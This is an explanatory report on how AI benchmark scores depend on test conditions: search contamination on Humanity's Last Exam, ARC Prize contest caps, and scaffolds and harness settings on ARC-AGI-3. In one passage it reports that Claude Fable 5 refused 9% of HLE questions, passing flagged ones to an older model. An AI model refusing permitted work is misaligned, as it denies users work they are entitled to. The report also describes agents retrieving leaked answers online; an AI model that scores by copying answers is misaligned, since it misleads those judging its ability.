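- With no search at all, Sonar Deep Research scored about a third of its normal HLE result.
- With only Hugging Face blocked, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell modestly.
- With only pages from before the benchmark's release, HLE scores were clearly lower than normal but still well above those without search.
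- On GPQA, none of the restrictions made much difference, probably because the agents could answer most of its questions from memory.

The result with older pages suggests that most of the benefit of search was legitimate, since nobody could have copied HLE onto the web before it existed, although contributors may have based some questions on material already online. The drop from excluding newer pages is harder to interpret, because some of those pages may have contained leaked answers and others may have been new research that a human expert would also have used. Perplexity's date filter was imperfect too, because it relied on information that some pages lack.

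The 3% figure may not apply to other systems. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with web search, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers guessed that some of these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The script could also have missed copies on other sites or under other names, so the true rate for Perplexity's agents may have been higher.

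Blocking Hugging Face is worthwhile but not enough, because papers, blogs and mirror sites can also contain the questions, and anyone can upload another copy. Han and colleagues recommended combining website filters with searches for the exact wording of questions in retrieved pages and reviews of what the agent did. They also wanted developers to publish their filters and their scores after filtering. These checks are easier when an agent's work is visible. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a follow-up on medical questions, used the open Tongyi Deep Research for its main experiments partly because researchers could inspect each of its searches.

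Anthropic used a stricter procedure when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the company's results, reports that Anthropic blocked both the search tool and the page reader from accessing sources known to discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript for signs that Mythos had found an answer in such a source. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong, even if the answer was right.

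Mythos scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The gain was a net 18% of the questions it got wrong without tools, about the same share as for Grok 4. So tools can still provide a large benefit after careful filtering. It isn't certain that Grok 4's gain would remain after such filtering, because Zoom found no mention of filtering in xAI's report.

### Scores with and without tools in 2026

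Reports of the "highest score" on HLE are still confusing because they often omit the test conditions. In February 2026, Live Science reported a record of 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Zoom's leaderboard, which covers only systems with tools, lists the same system at 53.4%. The lower score was presumably without tools. Zoom also lists full-exam and text-only scores separately. It marks systems whose developers mention some form of filtering, but warns that the mark doesn't mean the filtering was adequate.

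The next table lists some of the highest scores from April to September 2026. The September comparison comes from OpenAI and again uses each model's best score at any effort setting.

| System | Tools | Score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 65.0% | OpenAI's comparison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | 64.7% | Full exam; up to 3 million tokens; blocked sites and checked transcripts |
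| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 63.8% | OpenAI's comparison |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 63.6% | OpenAI's comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 57.2% | OpenAI's comparison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 56.8% | Reasoning only |
| Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute | Apparently not | 55.5% | Text-only questions; one answer each; maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Apparently not | 54.9% | Text-only questions; one answer each; maximum effort |

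The last two scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The firm doesn't say there whether the models had tools, but both scores are more than eight points below those in OpenAI's comparison, which suggests they didn't. The effect of tools may be a little larger than that gap, because scores on the text-only questions tend to be higher.

In OpenAI's comparison, Astra scored almost eight points below Fable 5.1 on HLE, despite its near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4. It also scored slightly below the 58.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The top score with tools barely changed between April and September, although it was still far below the roughly 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields.

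The 55.5% for Fable 5 is also a combined score. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a question as risky, they can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its tests, mostly in scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on HLE. If Opus 4.8 answered half of those correctly, it would have contributed about 4.5 of the 55.5 points, which is more than Zoom's lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

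By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved HLE to its list of legacy tests and replaced it in its main index with HLE-Diamond, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

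## Contest rules that cap compute and forbid outside services

The companies that set records on Humanity's Last Exam chose their own scaffolds, tools and budgets, but in a contest the organisers make those choices before anyone competes. ARC Prize runs its contests on Kaggle, with a budget too small for most of the systems described so far to finish the test. It uses looser rules for commercial models, so scores on the same benchmark come from very different conditions.

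### What the rules forbid

Entrants submit a notebook, a file of code that Kaggle runs on its own machines. In 2025 Chollet and colleagues gave each notebook four NVIDIA L4 chips, an allowance worth about $50 and twice the 2024 allowance. ARC Prize described this as the budget for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Each notebook had to finish within 12 hours and had no internet access, so entrants couldn't call GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on a company's servers. They could use only models whose weights they could load onto Kaggle's machines.

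The internet ban helps protect the private tasks, because asking a commercial model to solve a puzzle sends the puzzle to the company that runs the model. ARC Prize reported private scores only once, after the 2025 contest closed, so nobody could tune a system to the final test through repeated submissions.

Winners also have to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with almost no conditions. From 2025, teams had to do this before they learned their private score, so they couldn't keep their method secret after finding out whether they had won. ARC Prize kept the publication requirement and the internet ban for 2026.

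For commercial models, ARC Prize keeps its usual rules (tools off unless declared, no web search, one run and at most $10,000) because it wants every test-taker, human or AI, to follow the same procedure. It also requires a company's model service to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a business of that size has to make its models good at more than one benchmark.

Smaller teams can ask ARC Prize to verify an open-source system. The foundation introduced its verification programme because companies were announcing scores that they had obtained with different tasks and prompts, as ARC Prize explained at the time. The rules for these teams combine parts of the other two sets:

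| | Kaggle contest, 2025 | Open-source systems seeking verification | Commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written spending limit | About $50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 12 hours | None stated |
| Internet and outside models | No | Yes | No web search |
| Who builds the scaffold | The entrant | The entrant | ARC Prize, with tools off by default |
| Publication | Code, before the final score | Full solution | Test results, but not the model |

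ARC Prize also compares an open-source system's scores on the semi-private and public puzzle sets. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, it accepts a difference of up to three percentage points. A larger gap could mean the developer fitted the system to the public puzzles.

### What the small budget produced in 2025

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and none came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA (2025) identified the team as two of its researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, and said they had fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model of that size is small enough to run on the contest's hardware.

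NVARC improved on a system that another team, the ARChitects, had used in the 2024 contest. Before the contest run, the team trains a model on a large supply of artificial puzzles. During the run, the system trains the model a little further on the example pairs of each new puzzle before generating an answer. This further training, called test-time training, changes the model's weights during the run, as AlphaProof's weights changed during the 2024 Olympiad.

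The ARChitects (2025) explained that their original system searched the model's more probable outputs for candidate grids, then used a "product of experts" to pick the most probable one. This method combines the model's ratings of a candidate across several altered versions of the puzzle, such as rotated ones, so a grid rated highly in all versions beats one rated highly in only one. NVARC added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times.

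The $0.20 figure is probably the whole budget divided by the number of tasks. The semi-private and private sets together contain 240 tasks, and 240 times $0.20 is $48, almost exactly the contest's allowance. The figure may therefore be of little help in judging whether NVARC could have got the same score for less.

Commercial systems scored much higher in ARC Prize's tests at the time, with 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Poetiq's refinement loop. But they cost $2.20 and about $31 per task, respectively. On the contest's $50 budget, Opus 4.5 could have attempted about 22 tasks and solved perhaps eight, while Poetiq's system could have attempted only one. NVARC solved the equivalent of about 29 tasks out of 120.

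The rules also drew attention to methods that would never have led an uncapped leaderboard. The Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, won first prize for the best paper. Another winner, CompressARC, trains a new 76,000-parameter network from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card. These scores are low, but they are good evidence that some ARC puzzles don't require a large model or knowledge from the internet.

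### The same mathematics problems with and without a cap

ARC Prize tests contest entries and commercial models on different hidden sets. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which rewards open models for solving competition problems, allows a closer comparison between the two. Its second Kaggle contest, which ended in April 2025, had similar rules: no internet access, four L4 chips, and five hours for 50 problems with whole-number answers. A team from NVIDIA won this contest too, with 34 correct answers on the final set.

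The organisers later worked with OpenAI to test o3-preview at several compute levels on the 50 problems used for the contest's live leaderboard. The best contest entries had solved about two-thirds of them. o3-preview solved more than four-fifths at the lowest compute level and over nine-tenths at the highest.

Much of the gap therefore existed before OpenAI increased the compute. This suggests that o3-preview was a better model than the open ones entrants could use, but it doesn't prove it, because even o3-preview's lowest compute setting didn't have to fit on four L4 chips. A fairer test would also give the open models as much compute as o3-preview had, to show how much of the gap came from ability and how much from computing time.

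### The 2026 contests

For 2026, ARC Prize added a contest on ARC-AGI-3, the version of its benchmark made up of games without instructions. It awarded the first of two mid-season prizes for entries submitted by 30 June. All three winners ran small open models on Kaggle's machines (ARC Prize, 2026).

Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, built on a 27-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.6. The scaffold stores the state of the game in Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running short pieces of code. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on one region. When the conversation gets too long, the scaffold drops the oldest messages but keeps the instructions, so the model can keep playing indefinitely.

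The second-place entry, Reki, used Google's Gemma 4 to choose one to four moves at a time from images of recent frames. It updated its notes about every ten steps and used some handwritten rules to help choose where to click, such as preferring small objects that looked like buttons. The third-place entry, forge, worked in much the same way but could also generate several candidate moves and have a second component choose among them.

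Elaborate scaffolding seems to have helped these teams less than one might expect. Tufa Labs found that handmade tools made its model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and letting the model see images. The best run of forge had all its extra machinery switched off. These are the teams' own observations, not controlled experiments, and the models were small. A larger model might have used the same tools better or needed them even less.

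ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). NVARC had scored 24.03% a year earlier. If the 2026 machines were more powerful than those of 2025, they account for some of the 67-point rise, but probably not most of it.

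Chen's score is about level with the best commercial results of the summer, such as Claude Opus 5's 90.4% on the semi-private set in July. GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% in April, and contest submissions closed on 2 November, so open systems running without internet access reached 85% no more than about seven months after a commercial model did.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. When ARC Prize tested two of the newest commercial models with its minimal Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. Astra scored 100% when it could use OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions.

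The comparison is evidence of how much a suitable scaffold can help a small model on these games, though Tufa kept its scaffold fairly simple. It does not establish that Tufa's model is better than Astra, because the team spent months building a system for this one test, while the Standard harness gives a commercial model little beyond its own notes.

Some cheaper entries also did well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's, scored 35.69% on the contest's live ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the example pairs. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. The third-placed entry of 2025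 scored about the same on the private set.

### Do the caps make a better test?

The clearest benefit of the contest rules is that other people can build on the results. NVARC started from the ARChitects' published system. Case and Danger then combined NVARC's system with AlexNot and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Reki and forge both started from a template that ARC Prize had published. Nobody outside OpenAI can build on o3-preview in this way, and Zoom didn't publish enough about its combination of models for anyone to repeat it.

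ARC Prize strengthened this incentive in 2026 by changing what the largest ARC-AGI-2 prize rewards. In 2025 a team needed to score 85% to win the Grand Prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* now offers $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges rate on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%.

A small budget also makes it hard to win through repetition, so entrants have to get more out of each attempt. Even o3-preview's six-sample setting, at $27 per puzzle, would have used up $50 on its second puzzle, and the 1,024-sample setting couldn't have finished one.

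But the budget excludes work done before the contest run. The ARChitects thanked Lambda, a cloud-computing company, for sponsoring the computing they used to develop their 2025 entry, and NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles its members had made beforehand. A cost of $0.20 per task therefore leaves out the training and the time of very skilled engineers. Commercial prices, by contrast, have to help pay for a company's training, though one can't tell from the price how much of that training was relevant to ARC.

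Hidden tasks stop a system from memorising the answers, but ARC Prize has concluded that developers can still overfit if the public and private puzzles are too similar and a model trains on enough of the public ones. ARC Prize was discussing commercial models, but the point applies at least as much to contest entries, whose builders prepare only for ARC. Chen's 91.25% is strong evidence that the system can solve new puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 format, but much weaker evidence of general ability.

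The main objection to the rules is that they exclude the most capable systems. At the end of 2025, the best contest entry had solved a quarter of ARC-AGI-2, while Poetiq's system could already solve more than half, so the contest understated what AI could do. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that expensive searches show what AI will soon do cheaply. The 2026 contest supports him, since its winner, running on hardware that Kaggle supplies to entrants, did far better than Poetiq's system.

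The internet ban and the budget also exclude different systems. At four cents per task, DeepSeek V4 Flash could attempt all 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than $5. The 2025 budget would have covered ten such runs, but the rules would still have forbidden calling the model through DeepSeek's service. The rules exclude a system this cheap for reasons of secrecy and openness, not efficiency.

The caps seem reasonable for a contest meant to produce open research, but they make it a poor test of what AI can do. ARC Prize avoids most of this problem by also running tests without these caps, though those tests are supposed to have a cap of their own.

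### GPT-6 Astra and the $10,000 limit

In December 2024, ARC Prize used its $10,000 limit to separate o3's qualifying score from the score o3 got with far more compute. But in September 2026, every run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that ARC Prize published cost more than $10,000.

The figures are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation tested six levels of reasoning effort under each of its two conditions, so there were 12 runs:

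| Condition | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | All six runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness | $26,098 | $49,791 | $240,167 |
| Provider Adapter harness | $17,332 | $23,457 | $118,336 |

The cheapest run cost 1.7 times the limit, and the most expensive cost five times as much. ARC Prize doesn't explain the overruns in its post on Astra or in its testing policy. It updated the policy to describe the two harnesses and link to the Astra results, but left the limit in place without an exception for ARC-AGI-3. It also kept its leaderboard note that excludes systems costing $10,000 or more.

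The rule as written has no exemption for donated credits or for games, so neither of two possible explanations fits it. The foundation may have paid much less than these amounts, because it calculates costs from public retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies. The limit may also be left over from the puzzle versions, where a run has far fewer steps.

The inconsistency is mainly unfair to outside teams. Under the written rules, a group that wants ARC Prize to verify its own ARC-AGI-3 system still can't spend more than $10,000, while the foundation used at least $17,332 worth of compute on each run of OpenAI's system. The inconsistency doesn't make Astra's scores wrong, and ARC Prize published the cost next to each one.

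A dollar limit may also work badly for games. On a puzzle, longer reasoning usually costs more. But in these games, with the Standard harness, Astra was cheapest at its maximum reasoning effort and most expensive with reasoning turned off, probably because a model that works out how the game is played finishes in fewer moves, and each extra move adds to the cost. Strictly enforcing the $10,000 limit would have cut off all 12 runs, but a model that hadn't worked out the game would have been stopped earliest in its game.

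## The 2026 dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 test harness

Teams in the ARC-AGI-3 contest could build any scaffold that ran on Kaggle's machines. For commercial models, ARC Prize wanted a score with almost no scaffold, and people argued about that choice from the day the benchmark came out.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 with a post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules the player had to discover earlier.

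### How the score counts moves

The score depends on how few moves a player needs. ARC Prize calls it relative human action efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), and its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the formula. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k,

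game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The benchmark score is the average over all games.

On level 4 of a six-level game, an AI that needs 40 moves against a human baseline of 30 scores (30/40)², or 56%. The weights of the six levels add up to 21, so level 4 is worth 4/21 of the game, or 19 points out of 100, and the AI gets 10.7 of them. If it needed 60 moves, it would get only 4.8. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the human number of moves on a level (150 in this case), so any level that an AI completes in the official test scores at least 4%.

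An AI that beats the human baseline earns a bonus, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game. The first term in the game formula stops the bonus from raising the score above the weighted share of levels completed. (The formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132% on a level, while the report's text puts the maximum at 115%. The difference rarely matters because of the limit on the game score.)

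Only moves made in the game count towards the score, so an AI can reason for an hour, or try out thousands of moves in a simulation it has written, without losing points. This favours scaffolds that let a model write and run code.

A score of 100% is also much better than most people manage. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games by people who had never seen them, of which only 145, or 42%, finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

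ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and capped each level at 100%. It changed both rules in April, after finding that one lucky run could set the baseline and that a player who was very fast on most levels could still lose points for one slow level. It estimated that the change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### ARC Prize's case against scaffolds

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. The models had no tools, and each got the same short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should try to win.

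ARC Prize excluded task-specific scaffolds from its official ranking because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the scaffold's developer. It worried about two kinds of overfitting. A developer who has seen the public games can build a system that does well on those games and no others. A developer can also prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or writing strategies into its prompt.

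To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize published a scaffold that only replays human solutions. ARC Prize lists it at 95.3% on its community leaderboard, a separate ranking of mostly self-reported results.

Chollet defended the policy by arguing that general intelligence means solving any new task independently, as ordinary people can do with these games. An AI that needs a person to write special instructions for each new kind of task does not meet that definition.

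ARC Prize also had experimental evidence from scaffolds that it had paid researchers to build before the launch. One, from a team at Duke University, let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so the model didn't have to keep every board in its context. The researchers worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and ARC Prize then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke scaffold and 0.0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

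ARC Prize concluded from this that the format it used wasn't what held models back, because they could read the boards and send moves in it. It also concluded that success on games a scaffold's builder has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

The evidence supports the claim about the format, but these two games can't support the claim about unseen games. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but by ARC Prize's account, the researchers had worked with neither. The 97.1% score is therefore an example of a scaffold working on a game its builders hadn't used.

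BP35 may simply be harder. Only two of the 14 people who tried it finished, compared with six of 12 for TR87.

The Duke team's overall result also suggests that the scaffold transferred to games it was not developed on. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists an agent by the same team at 50.2% on the public games, dated 13 March, before the public launch. Each game is worth four percentage points, so the three development games contributed at most 12. If this is the version ARC Prize tested, it averaged at least 43% on the other 22 games.

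That is transfer between games in the same format. ARC Prize was also concerned about transfer to entirely new domains, which none of this tests. But ARC Prize made the stronger claim in its report, and the results don't support it. Tufa Labs' later win in the contest is better evidence of transfer, because the team developed its scaffold without access to the private games.

### Symbolica's 36% on the first day

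Symbolica AI announced a much higher score on launch day. Its *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, inside a scaffold built with the company's Agentica software, scored 36.08% on the 25 public games. The system completed 113 of 182 levels and seven whole games for $1,005.

In this scaffold, one copy of the model coordinates and never interacts with the game directly. It sends other copies to explore or play, and they return short written summaries, so the coordinator can keep an overall plan without filling its context with game boards.

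Symbolica compared its result with a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, which cost $8,900. ARC Prize published the same 0.25% score for the semi-private set, so Symbolica was probably comparing a score on public games with one on harder, hidden games. The gap is too large for the difference in difficulty to explain much of it, but "from 0% to 36%" makes the two scores seem more comparable than they are.

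The objection that got the most attention was about the prompt. The user lairv started a Hacker News discussion, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, and relayed the company's claim that the scaffold wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that the scaffold was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts.

A former Agentica developer replied that the software is general, but that each application needs its own interface and instructions for using it. The developer said the project was meant to test how well an agent could play using a simple interface, without being told any solutions. Chollet seems right about the prompts, but the developer also seems right that the underlying software is general.

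Symbolica's scaffold was clearly designed for this type of game, but its scores on individual games suggest that it wasn't fitted to the ones its builders knew. The system had already solved the same three games that the Duke team used, which were available before the launch. On launch day, it averaged 34% on those three and 36% on the other 22. Its scores varied widely, from 97.6% on one game to 0.2% on BP35.

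### Public scores near 100%

Over the following months, several scaffolds came close to a perfect score. Most let the model write code and keep a complete record of the game, and many had it build a working copy of the game in code.

Schema is one of the best documented. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a loop with four operations:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what the board will look like after each possible move.
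2. The scaffold runs the program on every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction.
3. The model chooses a goal, and a search algorithm looks for a route to it inside the program. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The scaffold plays the planned moves one at a time. It stops at the first result that the program didn't predict and returns control to the model.

In the game ls20, the player carries a coloured key. At one point the program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. When a prediction fails like this, the scaffold drops the rest of the plan, and the model has to add the missing rule and check it against the whole history.

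The researchers tested Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial coding agents that also let a model run code and keep notes.

| Model | Coding agent | Schema | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 points |
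| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 points |

With ARC Prize's minimal harness, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Fable 5 with Schema finished every game in fewer moves than the human baseline and used 57% of the human total across all 183 levels.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the scaffold and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. With the full scaffold, the model scored 72.9%. When it had to describe the rules in prose instead of code, it scored 58.8%. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from removing the check after each move, because the model then kept following plans that had already gone wrong.

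Schema leaves the model to discover the rules of each game, but it supplies much of the method for discovering them, including the cycle of prediction and testing, the search algorithms, and an adapter that lets the planner pick cells to click or restart a level. Schema later used the same four operations on two other sets of unfamiliar games, including DiG-bench, a set of text puzzles. GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema at maximum effort and 19 without it. That is decent evidence that Schema isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3, though all the tests involved games with rules to discover.

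NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up the small programs that run on graphics chips, and it could work on that task on its own for seven days. It keeps a memory of earlier work, and a supervisor steps in when it stops making progress. NVIDIA reported that AVO, using Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the 25 public games in 6,624 moves.

NVIDIA's team kept the agent but changed its tools and interface. Several parts of the interface followed VISTA, another scaffold that had completed all the public levels with Opus 5. The model received each board as text and a list of available actions, but no description of the rules. AVO is therefore a general agent with an interface for ARC-AGI-3, and that interface may reflect some of what its designers had learned from the benchmark.

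Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, got almost the same result with a simpler scaffold. Its write-up, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a scaffold that writes the current board to one file and the history of the game to another. Opus 5 searches the history, writes and runs scripts, and saves a list of moves in a third file. The scaffold plays those moves, records what happened and calls the model again. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

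The post presents this as the same minimal software that developers use every day. That may be true of the toolkit, but the design came from *PRO-LONG* (2026), the Duke team's later scaffold, whose creators had been working on ARC-AGI-3 since before the launch. *PRO-LONG* reports up to 97.4% on the public games with a short prompt, and a good result on the older computer game NetHack. So Strands contained little knowledge of individual games, but it started from a method that researchers had already tried on this benchmark.

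The table compares these scores with results from ARC Prize's minimal harness. All the scaffold scores are for public games. NOOA is a research scaffold that NVIDIA described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

| Scaffold and model | Scaffold, public games | Minimal harness, public games | Minimal harness, semi-private games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolica, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1% | | 0.5% |
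| NOOA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Schema, Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | about 20% | |
| Strands, Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | | 30.2% |
| AVO, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | | 30.2% |

NVIDIA and Strands both compared their results with the official score of about 30% for Opus 5. In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA describes AVO as raising the model from 30% to 100%, but it warns in the post that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution. The games, reasoning effort and scaffold all differed. Without a public score for Opus 5 in the minimal harness, nobody can calculate how much either scaffold added.

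GPT-5.6 Sol allows a fairer comparison, because ARC Prize tested it on the same 25 games. It scored 13.3% in that test, 85.1% in NOOA and 96.7% in Schema. The budgets weren't equal, as the NOOA paper acknowledges, but a good scaffold clearly made a large difference on these games.

It's less clear that the games were new to all of these systems. Zeng and colleagues list May 2026 as the training cutoff for Opus 5. By then the public games had been online for about two months, and ARC Prize had published 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them. Opus 5 could have learned from either. The models in the Schema experiments have cutoffs in January and February, before the full public set came out, so this is much less of a concern for the 99.2% result.

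A scaffold's developers can also learn from the games it is tested on. A system called Kepler scored 100% with Opus 5, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that these were final replays after its developers had worked on the same games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a scaffold played each game once, with an empty workspace and no built-in rules for particular games. Its author had developed it mostly on the game ls20 and wrote that only hidden games could directly test how well it generalised.

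### OpenAI's two settings

Official scores were also rising, though more slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private set. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 24 July, Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Five days later, OpenAI published an experiment suggesting that ARC Prize's harness had lowered the scores of OpenAI's models.

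OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the harness, the minimal one that ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness, handled each move:

1. The harness sent GPT-5.6 Sol the new board as text, together with the conversation so far.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a short reply that ended with a move.
3. The harness played the move and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
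4. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Because the model lost its private reasoning, it had to work out the game again at every move. It could see its past actions and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and conclusions that had led to those actions.

The 175,000-character limit held only about 43 boards, if each of a board's 4,096 cells takes one character. AVO, which played very efficiently, needed an average of 36 moves per level. A model playing at that pace would no longer see a level soon after finishing it, unless it had copied what it learned into newer notes. This matters a lot because later levels in the benchmark build on earlier ones.

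OpenAI's researchers connected the games to the company's Responses API, an interface through which other software can use its models, and turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The model therefore kept its private reasoning between moves and got a summary of old messages instead of losing them. Their limit was 175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters, but OpenAI says the two are nearly the same because its models read one cell as one token.

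GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, plausibly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. OpenAI published only the combined result, so the contribution of each setting can't be determined.

The finding also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's earlier analysis. After reviewing 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize blamed the models for failing to turn observations into a working theory. In a game about mirrored movement, for instance, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize described this as a failure to compress what the model had seen, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave the same way.

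OpenAI didn't rerun GPT-5.5, so this is only a possible explanation. It also fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model tended to stick to a wrong theory.

### Why 38.3% doesn't beat 30.2%

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, though OpenAI's post doesn't mention Opus 5. The scores aren't comparable because the 38.3% is for public games and the 30.2% is for semi-private ones, which ARC Prize deliberately made harder and different in kind.

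In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its 38.3% score with the two settings fell by the same proportion, it would get about 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5, but if it fell by the same 5.5 points, it would get about 33%, which is above. There is no good reason to prefer either calculation.

For the same reason, comparing 38.3% with 7.8% exaggerates the effect of the settings. They multiplied the score on the public games by 2.9, not by nearly five. Even a semi-private score of 38.3% wouldn't have shown which model was better, because Opus 5 might also have scored higher with settings that its own developer recommends.

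The official comparison between the two models may have been unfair too. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the gap between 7.8% and 30.2% partly reflects the interface. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

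### Where Chollet drew the line

Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge about its format. He accepted general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but thought this was fine if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

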